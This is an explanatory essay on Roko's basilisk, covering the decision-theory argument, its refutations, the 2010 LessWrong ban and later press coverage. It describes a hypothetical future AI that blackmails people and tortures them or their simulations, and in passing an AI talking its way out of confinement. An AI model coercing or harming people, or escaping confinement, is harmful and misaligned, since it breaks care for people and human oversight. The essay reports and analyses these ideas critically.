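# The Public Reception of Roko's Basilisk and Its Lessons for Discussing Suffering Risks

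## What Roko's basilisk claims and why it was rejected

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist but did too little to help create it. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and the long-term dangers of AI. The AI would not punish someone who had never heard of the idea, so reading the argument would seem to put the reader in danger.

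Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who had founded the forum in 2009, deleted the post within hours and banned the topic. The ban made the argument famous. Most people who know of it today heard of it that way, often in a garbled form, and few have seen the argument itself or the case against it. Both depend on a few ideas that LessWrong users in 2010 took for granted.

### The ideas behind the argument

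Yudkowsky also worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff worried that an AI far more capable than any human would destroy humanity unless its designers gave it the right goals. Yudkowsky called an AI with the right goals "Friendly AI", and his essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) discusses what those goals should be. He imagined a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can work out that Fred really wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would pursue "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and would act where the wishes people would have under those conditions agree. Yudkowsky noted that the text had gone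 out of date within two days, but people around the Institute still discussed CEV as a plan in 2010.

The argument also draws on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In its best-known puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent should consider only what its own act will cause. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing), so two causal reasoners get $1 each. This advice looks strange when the other player is an exact copy of oneself, because the copies will make the same move and can only get $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theory still recommends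 defecting in this case.

Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (TDT) to deal with such cases. The LessWrong Wiki summarizes it as the rule that an agent should decide as if it were determining the output of the computation it runs. A copy runs the same computation, so a TDT agent facing its copy sees a choice between both cooperating and both defecting, and it cooperates. The two don't need to communicate, and they may be far apart in space or time.

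In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. A Predictor that has never been wrong offers a player two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the Predictor has already put $1 million in it if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, or left it empty if it foresaw that the player would take both. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them, and gets $1,000. A TDT agent takes only the opaque box and gets $1 million. The outcome depends on what kind of chooser the player is, even though the Predictor has already acted.

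LessWrong users used the term "acausal trade" for mutually beneficial arrangements of this sort between parties who never interact. Acausal blackmail is the hostile version, in which a threat would work without any communication because the victim predicts what the threatener will do.

The name "basilisk" came after the argument. The legendary basilisk kills with a glance, and the British writer David Langford created a modern version in his short story "BLIT", which his website Ansible dates to the September/October 1988 issue of the magazine *Interzone*. In the story, a man spray-paints walls with an image that kills people who look at it, because the human brain cannot process it. Langford told Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* that he got the idea from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a music recording destroys the machine that plays it. A LessWrong user pointed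 out the argument's resemblance to Langford's image in a comment under Roko's post, and another user coined "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* gives the history of the name. The site's editors are hostile to LessWrong, but it preserves long passages of the deleted post.

The broader term "information hazard" refers to true information whose spread may cause harm, such as the specifications of a dangerous technology. LessWrong users also used it for an idea that supposedly harms whoever learns it, and they applied it to Roko's post in this sense.

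### The argument, step by step

The clearest reconstruction of the argument is in an article on the Alignment Forum, a research site that shares its wiki with LessWrong. In the article, Alice is a person alive now and Bob is an AI that will exist later.

1. Bob would be better off, by his own standards, if Alice had left him a large sum of money.
2. Bob cannot contact Alice, since he does not exist yet. But Alice knows exactly how Bob will behave, because she has his source code.
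3. According to that code, Bob will do things Alice likes if she left the money and things she dislikes if she did not.
4. Alice is certain that Bob will exist. She can therefore foresee what keeping her money will lead to, and she seems to have a compelling reason to pay.
5. By the time Bob exists, Alice has either paid or not paid, and nothing he does can alter that. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will not waste resources on punishing her. Alice can read this in his code too, so the threat has no force.
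6. If Bob follows TDT or a related theory, he reasons differently. Alice's accurate model of him is in effect a copy of him, running in the past. What he decides and what she foresaw go together, as they do for the player and the Predictor in Newcomb's problem. It now appears to pay Bob to be an agent that punishes.

Roko put an AI guided by CEV in Bob's place. An AI that carried out humanity's better wishes would prevent an enormous amount of death and misery (RationalWiki's editors mention the 150,000 or more people who die every day), so it would have reason to want an earlier start. Roko wrote that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. He thought the AI would be especially interested in people who had already considered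 this possibility, since they were best able to model the AI. Roko conceded that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an agent concerned only with total benefit and harm would accept a few victims to save many lives.

Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, though many later retellings present his argument as a pitch for donations. He wrote in the comments that the Institute should replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (x-risk is short for existential risk). He was using one of Yudkowsky's ideas, TDT, to attack another, CEV.

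The post gave donors who were already frightened the odd advice to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give away the winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so some version of the buyer would win, donate the money, and satisfy the AI. When a commenter asked Roko if he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

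### What a threat would be worth to Bob

Some invented numbers help show which parts of the argument matter. Suppose that if Alice pays, she loses 10 units and Bob gains 100. If Bob punishes her, he uses 1 unit of resources and she loses 1,000.

Alice's side of the calculation explains why the idea has frightened some people. Let *p* be Alice's estimate of the probability that Bob will exist and will punish her if she does not pay. Her expected loss is 1,000*p* if she keeps her money, and she is certain to lose 10 if she pays, so she should pay if *p* is above 1%. If the punishment were a thousand times worse, the threshold would fall to one in 100,000. A large enough penalty can outweigh almost any improbability, as in Pascal's wager.

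Bob's side looks quite different. His results depend on his policy and on whether Alice is a person who gives in to threats.

| Bob's policy | Alice gives in to threats | Alice never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| He punishes people who did not pay, and Alice knows it | Alice pays. Bob +100, Alice −10 | Alice does not pay. Bob −1, Alice −1,000 |
| He punishes nobody, and Alice knows it | Alice does not pay. Bob 0, Alice 0 | Alice does not pay. Bob 0, Alice 0 |
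| He punishes nobody, but Alice thinks he will | Alice pays. Bob +100, Alice −10 | Alice does not pay. Bob 0, Alice 0 |

Bob punishes Alice in only one of these six cases, after his threat has already failed. He loses one unit by doing so and gains nothing. If he can foresee that Alice will not give in, he does better to leave her alone. In both columns, bluffing is at least as good for him as punishing.

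### The objections

LessWrong users broadly rejected the argument as soon as Roko posted it. Even RationalWiki's editors, who stress how seriously some users took the basilisk, note that commenters on the post refuted it at length.

Commenters mostly objected that an AI that already exists would waste resources by punishing people for decisions they made long ago, so it would have no reason to follow through. This objection is decisive under causal decision theory but not under timeless decision theory (TDT), as Yudkowsky admitted on Reddit in 2014. If rational agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma because their decisions are linked, the same kind of link might also give a blackmailer a reason to carry out a threat. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise against its interest can also bind itself to carry out a threat against its interest. Someone who finds TDT attractive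 therefore needs another reason to dismiss the basilisk.

The most important objection concerns what Alice knows. TDT recommends cooperation only when each player has very good information about how the other decides. Alice in the wiki article has Bob's source code, but real people have nothing remotely like it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be open to this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to be. As the table shows, if Alice cannot distinguish a Bob who punishes from a Bob who bluffs, she will make the same decision either way, so Bob has no reason to spend resources on punishing her.

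A rough idea of the future AI is not enough to make the threat work, because worried people get that idea from a 2010 forum post and articles about it, and they would have read the same things whatever the AI turned out to be like. Their fear does not depend on the AI's actual policy, so it cannot reward the AI for having that policy. Timeless decision theory (TDT) does not remove this problem, since it requires accurate knowledge of the AI. Yudkowsky added that he knew of other obstacles but withheld them in case someone found a way around the ones he had described. Readers can give little weight to objections they have not seen, but the case against the basilisk does not need them.

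Alice can also adopt a policy of refusing blackmail. If Bob foresees that she will refuse, he gains nothing by threatening her. In his angry comment under the original post, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept every beneficial acausal trade and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". The idea fits a wider move in decision theory towards what Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call policy selection, in which an agent chooses the best general rule for responding to situations instead of the best act in each one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory, a successor to TDT. Under this theory, the victim in a standard blackmail case should refuse to pay, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

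Yudkowsky has applied similar reasoning to a different problem, in which two people can share a sum of money only if they agree on the split. If he considers $5 a fair demand and the other person insists on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more than the fair amount, and Yudkowsky does not have to threaten anything in return.

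A policy of refusing blackmail protects people if Bob can predict who will refuse. If he can't, he might threaten everybody, since with the numbers above a single payer would cover the cost of punishing a hundred people who refused. For the version in which the AI punishes a simulated copy of someone long dead, RationalWiki's editors argue that an AI that can't predict a person's refusal has too poor a model of that person to base a deal on, or too poor a copy to count as the same person. This argument is persuasive but informal. According to the Alignment Forum article, nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Nor has anybody shown that TDT or its relatives do give in to blackmail, and if they did, that would count against them as theories of rational choice.

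A separate objection is that Bob is only one of the AIs Alice might imagine. Suppose she also considers Carol, an AI that will punish people who helped Bob. Paying then costs 10 plus 1,000 times the probability of Carol, and not paying costs 1,000 times the probability of Bob. Alice should pay only if Bob is more probable than Carol by over one percentage point. Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably, and Roko himself made a similar point in 2020. Defenders of the basilisk can reply that an AI that rewards its own creation is more natural to expect than one that punishes it, so the two do not cancel out exactly. If the punishment is terrible enough, even a small difference in probability is sufficient, so the objection is weaker on its own than it first seems. But it requires defenders to compare the probable motives of different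 superintelligences, about which people in 2010 knew almost nothing, rather than just show that a punishing AI is possible.

The AI that Roko described is also unlikely to exist. Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, and said he would build a different AI if he ever expected this of a design. His 2004 essay supports this view, because under CEV the AI needs broad agreement among people's improved wishes before it takes any specific action, and strong disagreement can easily stop it. A programme of torture seems unlikely to meet that standard. Even *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post defending the argument, concedes that the original AI seems unlikely to exist.

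RationalWiki's editors add that the argument needs a series of further assumptions. For example, if the AI punishes a simulation, the threat frightens only people who regard a simulated copy as themselves. They also cite the novelist Charles Stross, who observed that an AI that improves itself from a simple "seed" would owe very little to any individual human. Punishing people for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendants.

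### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale. It differs from an extinction risk in that people or other sentient beings live on in a terrible state. Such an outcome could be intended or could be a by-product of indifference. Roko's basilisk would be one narrow and much contested type, in which an AI deliberately inflicts suffering to influence choices made before it existed. It might not be large enough to qualify. Roko thought the victims might be the less generous half of the people then working to reduce existential risk, who were few in 2010, so the suffering would become astronomical only if it lasted an immense time or the AI made a great many copies of them. He expected a world of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored the whole problem.

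## The deletion and ban on LessWrong in 2010

Roko published his post on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", according to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*. The trick was the lottery scheme, which was meant to relieve generous people of several worries, including the punishing AI. Roko expected readers to doubt that anybody could take such a threat seriously enough to act on it, so he wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute was "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". He withheld the name because the person wanted to stay anonymous.

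Yudkowsky quoted that remark at the top of his reply, which *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, dates to 24 July. He wrote that he didn't usually talk like this, called Roko an idiot, and switched to capitals: "YOU DO NOT THINK IN SUFFICIENT DETAIL ABOUT SUPERINTELLIGENCES" that might want to blackmail you. He argued that only thinking about them in such detail could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He ended by telling readers who wondered why he was shouting about something that sounded crazy that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

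Yudkowsky then deleted the post and all its comments, including the early refutations, and banned the topic. The ban lasted until 2015. Users could still complain about the ban, but Yudkowsky removed comments that discussed the idea itself and warned that people who restored deleted comments risked being removed from the site.

Roko seems to have come round to part of this view. Users who had followed the thread reported that he agreed, after some discussion, that spreading the idea was dangerous, and he then removed his other contributions from LessWrong. He later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", in a post that Wikipedia cites from a copy archived on 7 December 2010. His regret extended well beyond the basilisk to the whole effort to save the world from AI. A comment from the same month in the LessWrong thread *Best career models for doing research?*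 is almost certainly his too. Its writer had spent five years learning about the future of AI, partly at the Singularity Institute and in Oxford, and was "seriously disappointed by all this knowledge". He complained that people blame the messenger, and that anyone who tries to help bears all the burden and almost certainly fails. Yet he accepted that people were right to keep the remaining dangerous ideas to themselves.

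### Yudkowsky's reasons, then and later

In his July comment, Yudkowsky justified the ban by saying that the post might "give people horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. In the same comment, he doubted that anybody, himself included, knew enough for the blackmail to work. He also thought a Friendly AI would probably act to cancel out the effects of any real blackmail, which would remove the blackmailer's motive.

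In December 2010, in the comments under a protest post called *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had deleted Roko's post "strictly to protect readers" and hadn't realized at the time that there was also an "immediate damage mode" for unusually vulnerable people. This is hard to reconcile with a July comment that put nightmares first. Perhaps he meant that he learned only afterwards how badly some readers had taken the post. He added that this class of ideas had been obvious to him since 2004 or 2005, and that only people working on the actual code of a rapidly self-improving AI had any legitimate reason to think about it. He expected that his job would one day require him to check whether any damage had been done and repair it if possible, so he evidently did not regard the danger as purely hypothetical.

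Yudkowsky gave the fullest explanation on Reddit in August 2014, and the Alignment Forum article reproduces long passages of it. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had been shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured "had promptly posted it to the public Internet". He also made the mistake of not saying plainly that he thought Roko was wrong. He found it so obvious that no AI guided by CEV would torture people that he skipped that point and thought at once about the whole family of similar scenarios, forgetting that his readers would not do the same.

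Yudkowsky now explained that he had deleted the post because he "was afraid some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard. He argued that no variant could do anybody any good, so even a small chance of harm justified the deletion, whether or not Roko's version was true. He compared the case to Langford's story about a lethal image, in which the decent characters try to clean it off the walls.

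In both 2010 and 2014, Yudkowsky wanted to protect readers, saw no reason for ordinary people to think about the subject, and blamed Roko for publishing something that Roko himself believed to be harmful. A reader of the July 2010 comment would naturally conclude that Roko's post itself had raised the risk of something terrible, but in 2014 Yudkowsky placed the danger in a repaired version that nobody had yet produced. He put the nightmares first in July, but did not include them among his reasons in the 2014 passages.

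Yudkowsky did not invent his 2014 account after the fact. During the arguments over the ban, he told another user that Roko's original post "was, in fact, wrong" and that correctly programmed Friendly AIs should not be a threat. His hedges in July also support the account. But his July comment contained the phrase "a genuinely dangerous thought", and an outsider could not have learned from it that he rejected Roko's conclusion. People who thought the argument frightened him were mistaken, but he had given them good reason to think so.

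### The protests

The first complaints appeared within days in an open thread, a LessWrong page for general conversation. One user asked Yudkowsky to restore the post and wrote that Roko had every right to be angry at losing it over an "infinitesimal far-fetched chance of an AI going wrong". Another replied that a post that raised the chance of an AI disaster by even a trillionth of a percent was almost certainly not worth keeping. A third objected that nobody could put a probability on such an effect, or even tell whether it was positive or negative. This user argued that deleting posts on these grounds made the community look slightly more like "paranoid nutjobs", and that the deletion might itself raise the risk if it made people less willing to listen to warnings about AI.

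This is a good objection, and it applies beyond this one post. Anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an immense harm can justify almost any act of suppression if they count the harm on only one side. The user who wanted the post restored asked what people would do about an imminent danger if a thought experiment was enough to make them abandon open discussion. He also said he had saved copies of all Roko's posts and of the comments Yudkowsky had deleted, so the deletion had not removed the text from circulation among LessWrong's users.

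Others in the thread pleaded with newcomers not to look. One warned that the conversation aroused curiosity, that this was affecting readers' judgement, and that they should stop reading anyway. He ended by admitting that curiosity would win, but wrote this in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet.

In October 2010, a user called waitingforgodel protested against censorship on LessWrong by announcing that he would raise existential risk by 0.0001% every time a moderator censored something. In December, Yudkowsky deleted comments from a thread about research careers. Waitingforgodel then posted *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, in which he reported that he had carried out his threat 20 minutes after a deletion. The careers thread links to the post and lists its date as 10 December 2010 and its score as minus 75 points.

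He planned to do it with emails and phone calls. He promised to answer each of Yudkowsky's deletions by promoting a law that he thought conservatives would find easy to support and that would make a badly designed AI more likely to arrive first. He didn't regard this as blackmail. He argued that he was changing the moderator's incentives, just as a government changes drivers' incentives by fining them for not wearing seat belts and a moderator changes users' incentives by threatening to ban them for posts he dislikes.

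Readers calculated that, with about 6.79 billion people alive, a 0.0001% rise in the chance of human extinction amounts to 6,790 expected deaths for one deleted comment, without counting future generations. One commenter doubted the calculation and put the effect of a few emails at 10⁻¹⁵ or less, at least a billion times smaller than claimed. Another explained that the comparison with a seat-belt fine fails because the fine falls on the driver who broke the rule, is roughly in proportion to the offence, and comes from a legislature that voters can replace. Waitingforgodel's penalty fell on everyone in the world, and he was accountable to no one.

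Yudkowsky held that the only correct response was to ignore the threat, and he continued the deletions. He had recommended the same policy against blackmailing AIs, and it worked here, since waitingforgodel gained nothing from the threat. The threat did lose other critics of the ban some support. Several people in the thread still thought the deletions were wrong, but they first had to explain that they did not endorse a plan to endanger humanity.

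### The case for deleting the post

Supporters of the ban had better arguments than their reputation suggests. One commenter summed up the main one by saying that thinking about the topic "either changes nothing or hurts tremendously with tiny probability" and cannot help to the same degree. He put the chance that it could hurt him at zero, but still thought people should discourage discussion of it. On this view, a moderator can have reason to remove the discussion without believing in the basilisk, because even a tiny chance of great harm outweighs the lack of any comparable benefit.

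A second argument for the deletion was that the post itself upset some readers. By December, users were citing at least two reports of severe distress among readers with obsessive tendencies. A defender of the deletion compared the post to the *Pokémon* episode that set off seizures in vulnerable viewers, which a broadcaster should not keep showing just because most of the audience is unaffected. Several users who had read the post said they regretted it. One, who usually disliked secrecy, called it "the only information that I know and wish I did not know". Another user had not read it and was pleased that somebody had removed it before he could.

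Supporters of the ban also had a reason to avoid the public debate critics wanted over whether the idea was dangerous. Anyone who followed the full debate would learn the idea and could no longer choose not to know it. The ban also seemed to restrict discussion very little, since the site had banned only one topic in its 20 months. One researcher, whose own work Roko had garbled in the post, offered to bet $500 against $50 that no other topic would be banned in the next 20 months, excluding spam, threats, stalking and the like.

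The two kinds of harm call for different measures. If the harm is distress, a moderator can remove the post with a calm note. Or, as one critic of the ban proposed, the moderator can add a warning or encode the post in ROT13 so that people have to choose to read it, and recommend therapy. None of these measures requires deleting the rebuttals, which a frightened reader needs most.

Only the other worry, that discussion might give some AI a motive or help somebody repair the argument, supports a ban on the whole subject. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that experts should never discuss such hazards, even to explain why a particular proposal fails. That rule makes much less sense for an argument that affects people only if they believe it than for a weapon recipe, where explaining a fault may show the next person how to correct it. People who have already been hurt by Roko's post gain a great deal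 from a good refutation, so the claim that discussion has no benefit is false for them. The objections to the basilisk also leave very little of the danger that the rule was supposed to contain.

Some users wanted to discuss the idea, because an AI might think of it too and it would be better to find a solution in advance. Yudkowsky replied to a related question that this was "not a difficult research problem on which I require assistance". He may have been right about the difficulty, but outsiders could not check.

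### What the angry comment did

The most striking evidence against the deletion comes from a reader who was harmed. He saw the post when it was new and didn't take it seriously, but became distressed later, when he read that Yudkowsky had censored it and concluded that others on the site took the idea very seriously. He attributed much of his suffering to anxiety, depression and isolation. A single account can't establish how common this pattern was, but it does illustrate how it works. Most readers can't judge an argument about timeless decision theory, so they look at how experts react, and the site's best-known expert had responded vehemently, in capital letters.

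People who had missed the post went looking for it. One wrote that he had looked for it as soon as he heard about the commotion and had been disappointed. Another found it easily and was unharmed. A newcomer reading old threads became "extremely curious" and asked for an explanation, but was urged to drop the matter for his own safety and comfort. He did so for the time being, but a warning like that makes a silly idea look like forbidden knowledge.

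This is the Streisand effect, named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The researcher who had offered the bet thought the deletion was well intended and that, for most people, knowing the idea probably did do more harm than good. He still judged the deletion a mistake, because it had caused more fear and led more people to read the material than leaving it alone would have. Four years later, users of *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about a comic strip that mentioned the basilisk, were making the same complaint. One wrote that Yudkowsky's reaction had damaged the site's reputation and that he could have foreseen it. Another argued that he had little right to object when people learned a distorted version elsewhere, since he had removed the accurate one. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post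 that discusses Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still uses the ban to show how unhinged the ideas on his website were.

Rob Bensinger, who otherwise defended LessWrong against its critics in the press, argued in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko publicly if he thought somebody might repair Roko's argument. If he didn't think so, or stopped thinking so after a little more analysis, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards. The angry comment was a mistake in either case, but the deletion alone is harder to condemn.

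One commenter under Bensinger's post found the mistake so obvious that he suspected Yudkowsky of starting the scandal to promote his site. Another replied that people get angry when they see someone break a rule they care about, and that anger and haste lead to bad decisions. Anger is the more plausible explanation, since LessWrong carried no advertising and the publicity was bad. It also matches Yudkowsky's own account.

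The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards* that in many cases "the best response is no response", which means carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. The Alignment Forum article quotes this alongside its own advice that anyone holding truly dangerous information should be careful about suppressing it visibly. Bostrom's point is that the response is itself information. If Yudkowsky had ignored the post or answered it in two dull paragraphs, he would have signaled that it was one more odd argument on a forum full of them, and readers would probably have forgotten it. Neither that nor the ban would have helped the person with the nightmares, who had known the idea before Roko posted it.

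Yudkowsky could also have privately asked Roko to take the post down. Roko would quite possibly have agreed, since he quickly accepted that the idea might do harm. Yudkowsky seems to have had this alternative in mind when he acknowledged his error. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* records that he called removing the post "a huge mistake", but at least one participant in the 2010 arguments took him to mean that a private request would have been better, not that the post should have stayed up.

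### The suppressions nobody hears about

A commenter under Bensinger's post saw a serious problem with drawing a general rule from the basilisk, which is that people notice censorship only when it fails. Suppression might work 99 times in 100, with the basilisk as the exception, and someone who studied only the famous cases would still conclude that it always fails. The commenter gave examples from Reddit, whose code LessWrong was built on. Moderators there can delete a comment so that its author still sees it, and most authors never notice. A bot on Reddit's technology forum removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone found out, and one user went three years without learning that nobody else could see what he wrote. Others in the thread were sceptical, because they thought an active user would soon wonder why nobody replied and that a few extreme cases were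 weak evidence about the usual one.

The objection is right that one failure can't show that suppression generally fails, and the Alignment Forum article calls the basilisk an isolated and unusual incident from which it may not be possible to conclude much. But in all the examples of success, moderators acted without telling anyone. Yudkowsky announced his decision in a furious comment on a post that many people had already read, and at least one of them kept a copy. The objection therefore gives some support to deleting posts quietly, but none to the way he did it.

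LessWrong users noticed even quiet deletions. In the careers thread of December 2010, a user was puzzled that nobody had answered a comment in which he touched on Roko's post and asked to be told if he had said too much, so that he could edit it. He checked and found that it had been deleted. Another user called this creepy, writing, "Even the people being censored don't know it." By then, Waitingforgodel was running a program to detect deletions and planning a website to republish the deleted material. In 2014, Yudkowsky also removed people from LessWrong's Facebook group, without telling them why, after discussions there of a magazine article about the basilisk. He wrote that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only people who mocked the basilisk. One of those removed had spent months wondering what he had done wrong.

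## RationalWiki, Slate and the press, 2010 to 2015

The ban covered only LessWrong, so people who wanted to know what Roko had written looked elsewhere. For several years most of them ended up at RationalWiki, a volunteer-edited site that already had an unfriendly article about LessWrong. Late in 2010 an anonymous editor added a passage to the article saying that Yudkowsky was deleting every post that contained a certain idea, one so horrible and "utterly Cuthulian" (a misspelt reference to Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu) that he had to keep it from people to protect their sanity. The editor wrote that simply knowing about the idea was supposed to make it more likely to come true, and added, "Yes they really do believe that."

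The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments and the deletions. These were some evidence of Yudkowsky's own view, since he had plainly treated the subject as dangerous, but poor evidence of what everyone else on the site thought. The refutations had disappeared along with Roko's post, so an outsider looking for LessWrong's opinion of the basilisk found Yudkowsky's furious comments and the deletions.

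### How RationalWiki became the main source

The passage grew into a separate article, partly because frightened people wrote in. According to that article, *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki was about the only site that mentioned the idea, and distressed LessWrong readers began emailing its editors for help with something their own forum refused to discuss. The editors responded with a long section for worried readers, which made an openly mocking website the main place where a frightened LessWrong user could find the case against the basilisk. They listed the assumptions the argument needs, told readers that others had been through the same fear and calmed down, and suggested spending time with people outside LessWrong, "though possibly not philosophers". They also recommended a therapist if the anxiety persisted.

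The name "Roko's basilisk" helped the story spread. In the first months, LessWrong users commonly called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post", which meant nothing to outsiders. The new name dates from early 2011, and RationalWiki's editors found that Google searches for it became noticeable only in late 2012. By then, journalists who wrote about LessWrong were using the subject as a "reliable space-filler", in the editors' words.

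Yudkowsky had one good chance to change the story before the national press took it up. About two and a half years after the post, he opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and took part in it. By the account of RationalWiki's editors, he kept telling his opponents that their arguments were flawed without saying why, and he tried to replace the name "Roko's basilisk" with an obscene one. The editors are not neutral witnesses, but his refusal to explain himself fully is consistent with what he wrote elsewhere. Because his rule was not to discuss such hazards, even to refute them, his critics ended up explaining his position.

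RationalWiki's editors had trouble following Roko's dense post and explained an important part of it badly, mistaking his attack on Yudkowsky's plan for an argument in its favour. In 2015 their article still introduced the basilisk as an argument "used to try and suggest" that people should accept certain ideas about superintelligence, "or even donate money to them".

### MetaFilter, June 2014

The thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), on the community weblog MetaFilter, shows how the story looked to people who learned of it through RationalWiki. The member who started the thread on 15 June copied several sentences from RationalWiki nearly word for word. These described LessWrong readers in serious distress, and others who were trying to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that a future AI could not reconstruct and torture them.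 The post ended with a joke that anyone who had now heard of the basilisk for the first time might have put "a perfect future simulation of" themselves in danger.

Eleven minutes later, a member called shivohum wrote that LessWrong's users were as rational "as Objectivists are objective or Scientologists are scientific". Sixty-one people marked the comment as a favourite, more than any other in the thread's first half-hour. The link also changed another member's mildly favourable impression of LessWrong. He had always taken it for a "pretty low-key forum for discussing cognitive biases" and wrote that he could not have imagined this.

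Some members did try to assess the argument. Jonathan Livengood divided it into a theory of personal identity, a claim about what an advanced AI could simulate, and a claim that the AI would gain something by torturing the simulation. He could not see how these formed an argument. He thought timeless and causal decision theory give the same advice in most situations, and did not see how the torture story was enough like Newcomb's problem to be an exception. Another member rejected the basilisk, arguing that an imaginary punisher might object to anything, including help in creating it.

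The same member found it strange that people who feared a punishing AI would hide their own tracks "rather than trying to stop AI from being developed". Roko had reached nearly the same conclusion, at least about the kind of AI he was discussing. The summary the member had read did not include what Roko wanted, so he came to the idea independently and used it as a reason to think the believers were foolish.

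One member objected that the thread was judging a community by its worst episode. He compared this to judging MetaFilter by the ugliest quarrel in its history, after which five members deleted their accounts. Seven people marked his comment as a favourite.

### Auerbach's article in Slate

On 17 July 2014 the online magazine Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", an article by its technology columnist David Auerbach. It brought the story to a far larger readership and supplied many of the phrases later writers used.

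Auerbach opened with a warning in capital letters that reading on "may commit you to an eternity of suffering and torment". He compared the basilisk to Slender Man and other internet legends, then asked readers if they were sure they wanted to continue. He was plainly joking, but the joke lets readers imagine the fear for a moment and suggests that somebody else feels it in earnest. This kind of warning was still in use in March 2025, when the popular science site IFLScience headed its article *Roko's Basilisk* with the words "The 'Banned' Thought Experiment You Might Regret Reading About".

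Slate's subheadline, which Singler records in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, was "Why Are Techno-Futurists So Freaked Out by Roko's Basilisk?" The question presupposes that they were afraid. The article itself never uses the phrase "freaked out", and it is inconsistent about who believed what. Near the beginning, Auerbach named the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as backers of Yudkowsky's institute, then wrote that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it". It is unclear whether "it" means the basilisk or the general expectation of superintelligent machines, and he offered no evidence that Thiel or Kurzweil had an opinion about the basilisk. Later he narrowed the claim to "at least some of the LessWrong members", who he said accepted all the ideas that made the basilisk dangerous. He did not name any of them or estimate how many there were.

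Auerbach was more careful about Yudkowsky. He told readers that Yudkowsky did not censor the topic "because he believes it exists or will exist" but because he considered the idea itself dangerous. This is fair, and more accurate than much of what others later wrote relying on Slate. But when Auerbach quoted the angry comment of July 2010, he went from the shouted lines straight to the passage about a "genuinely dangerous thought", leaving out Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail and his doubt that anybody was vulnerable to it. Without those sentences, the comment reads like an outburst from someone who thinks the threat works. Slate's remark that Roko had brought several users "to the point of breakdown" is a separate problem with its own history.

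Auerbach's explanation of the argument also contained errors that made LessWrong users look more credulous. He called Roko's benevolent AI "somewhat malevolent" and, a few lines later, "evil", and wrote that Roko's readers had to choose between helping it and being condemned to suffer. He left out Roko's objection to building such an AI. He also relied on the idea that the reader might already be living in a simulation run by the basilisk. RationalWiki points out that Roko did not use this idea. Stuart Armstrong had introduced it on LessWrong in February 2010, in a story about an AI that talks its way out of confinement.

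The largest gap is in the comparison with Newcomb's problem. Auerbach described a version in which the basilisk offers two boxes and "has told you" what they contain. No future AI has told anyone anything, and nobody can predict such an AI's decisions well enough to know them without being told. Auerbach did not point out that his version assumes this knowledge, so his readers could not see the weakest point in the argument or learn that LessWrong users had attacked the threat's credibility from the first day.

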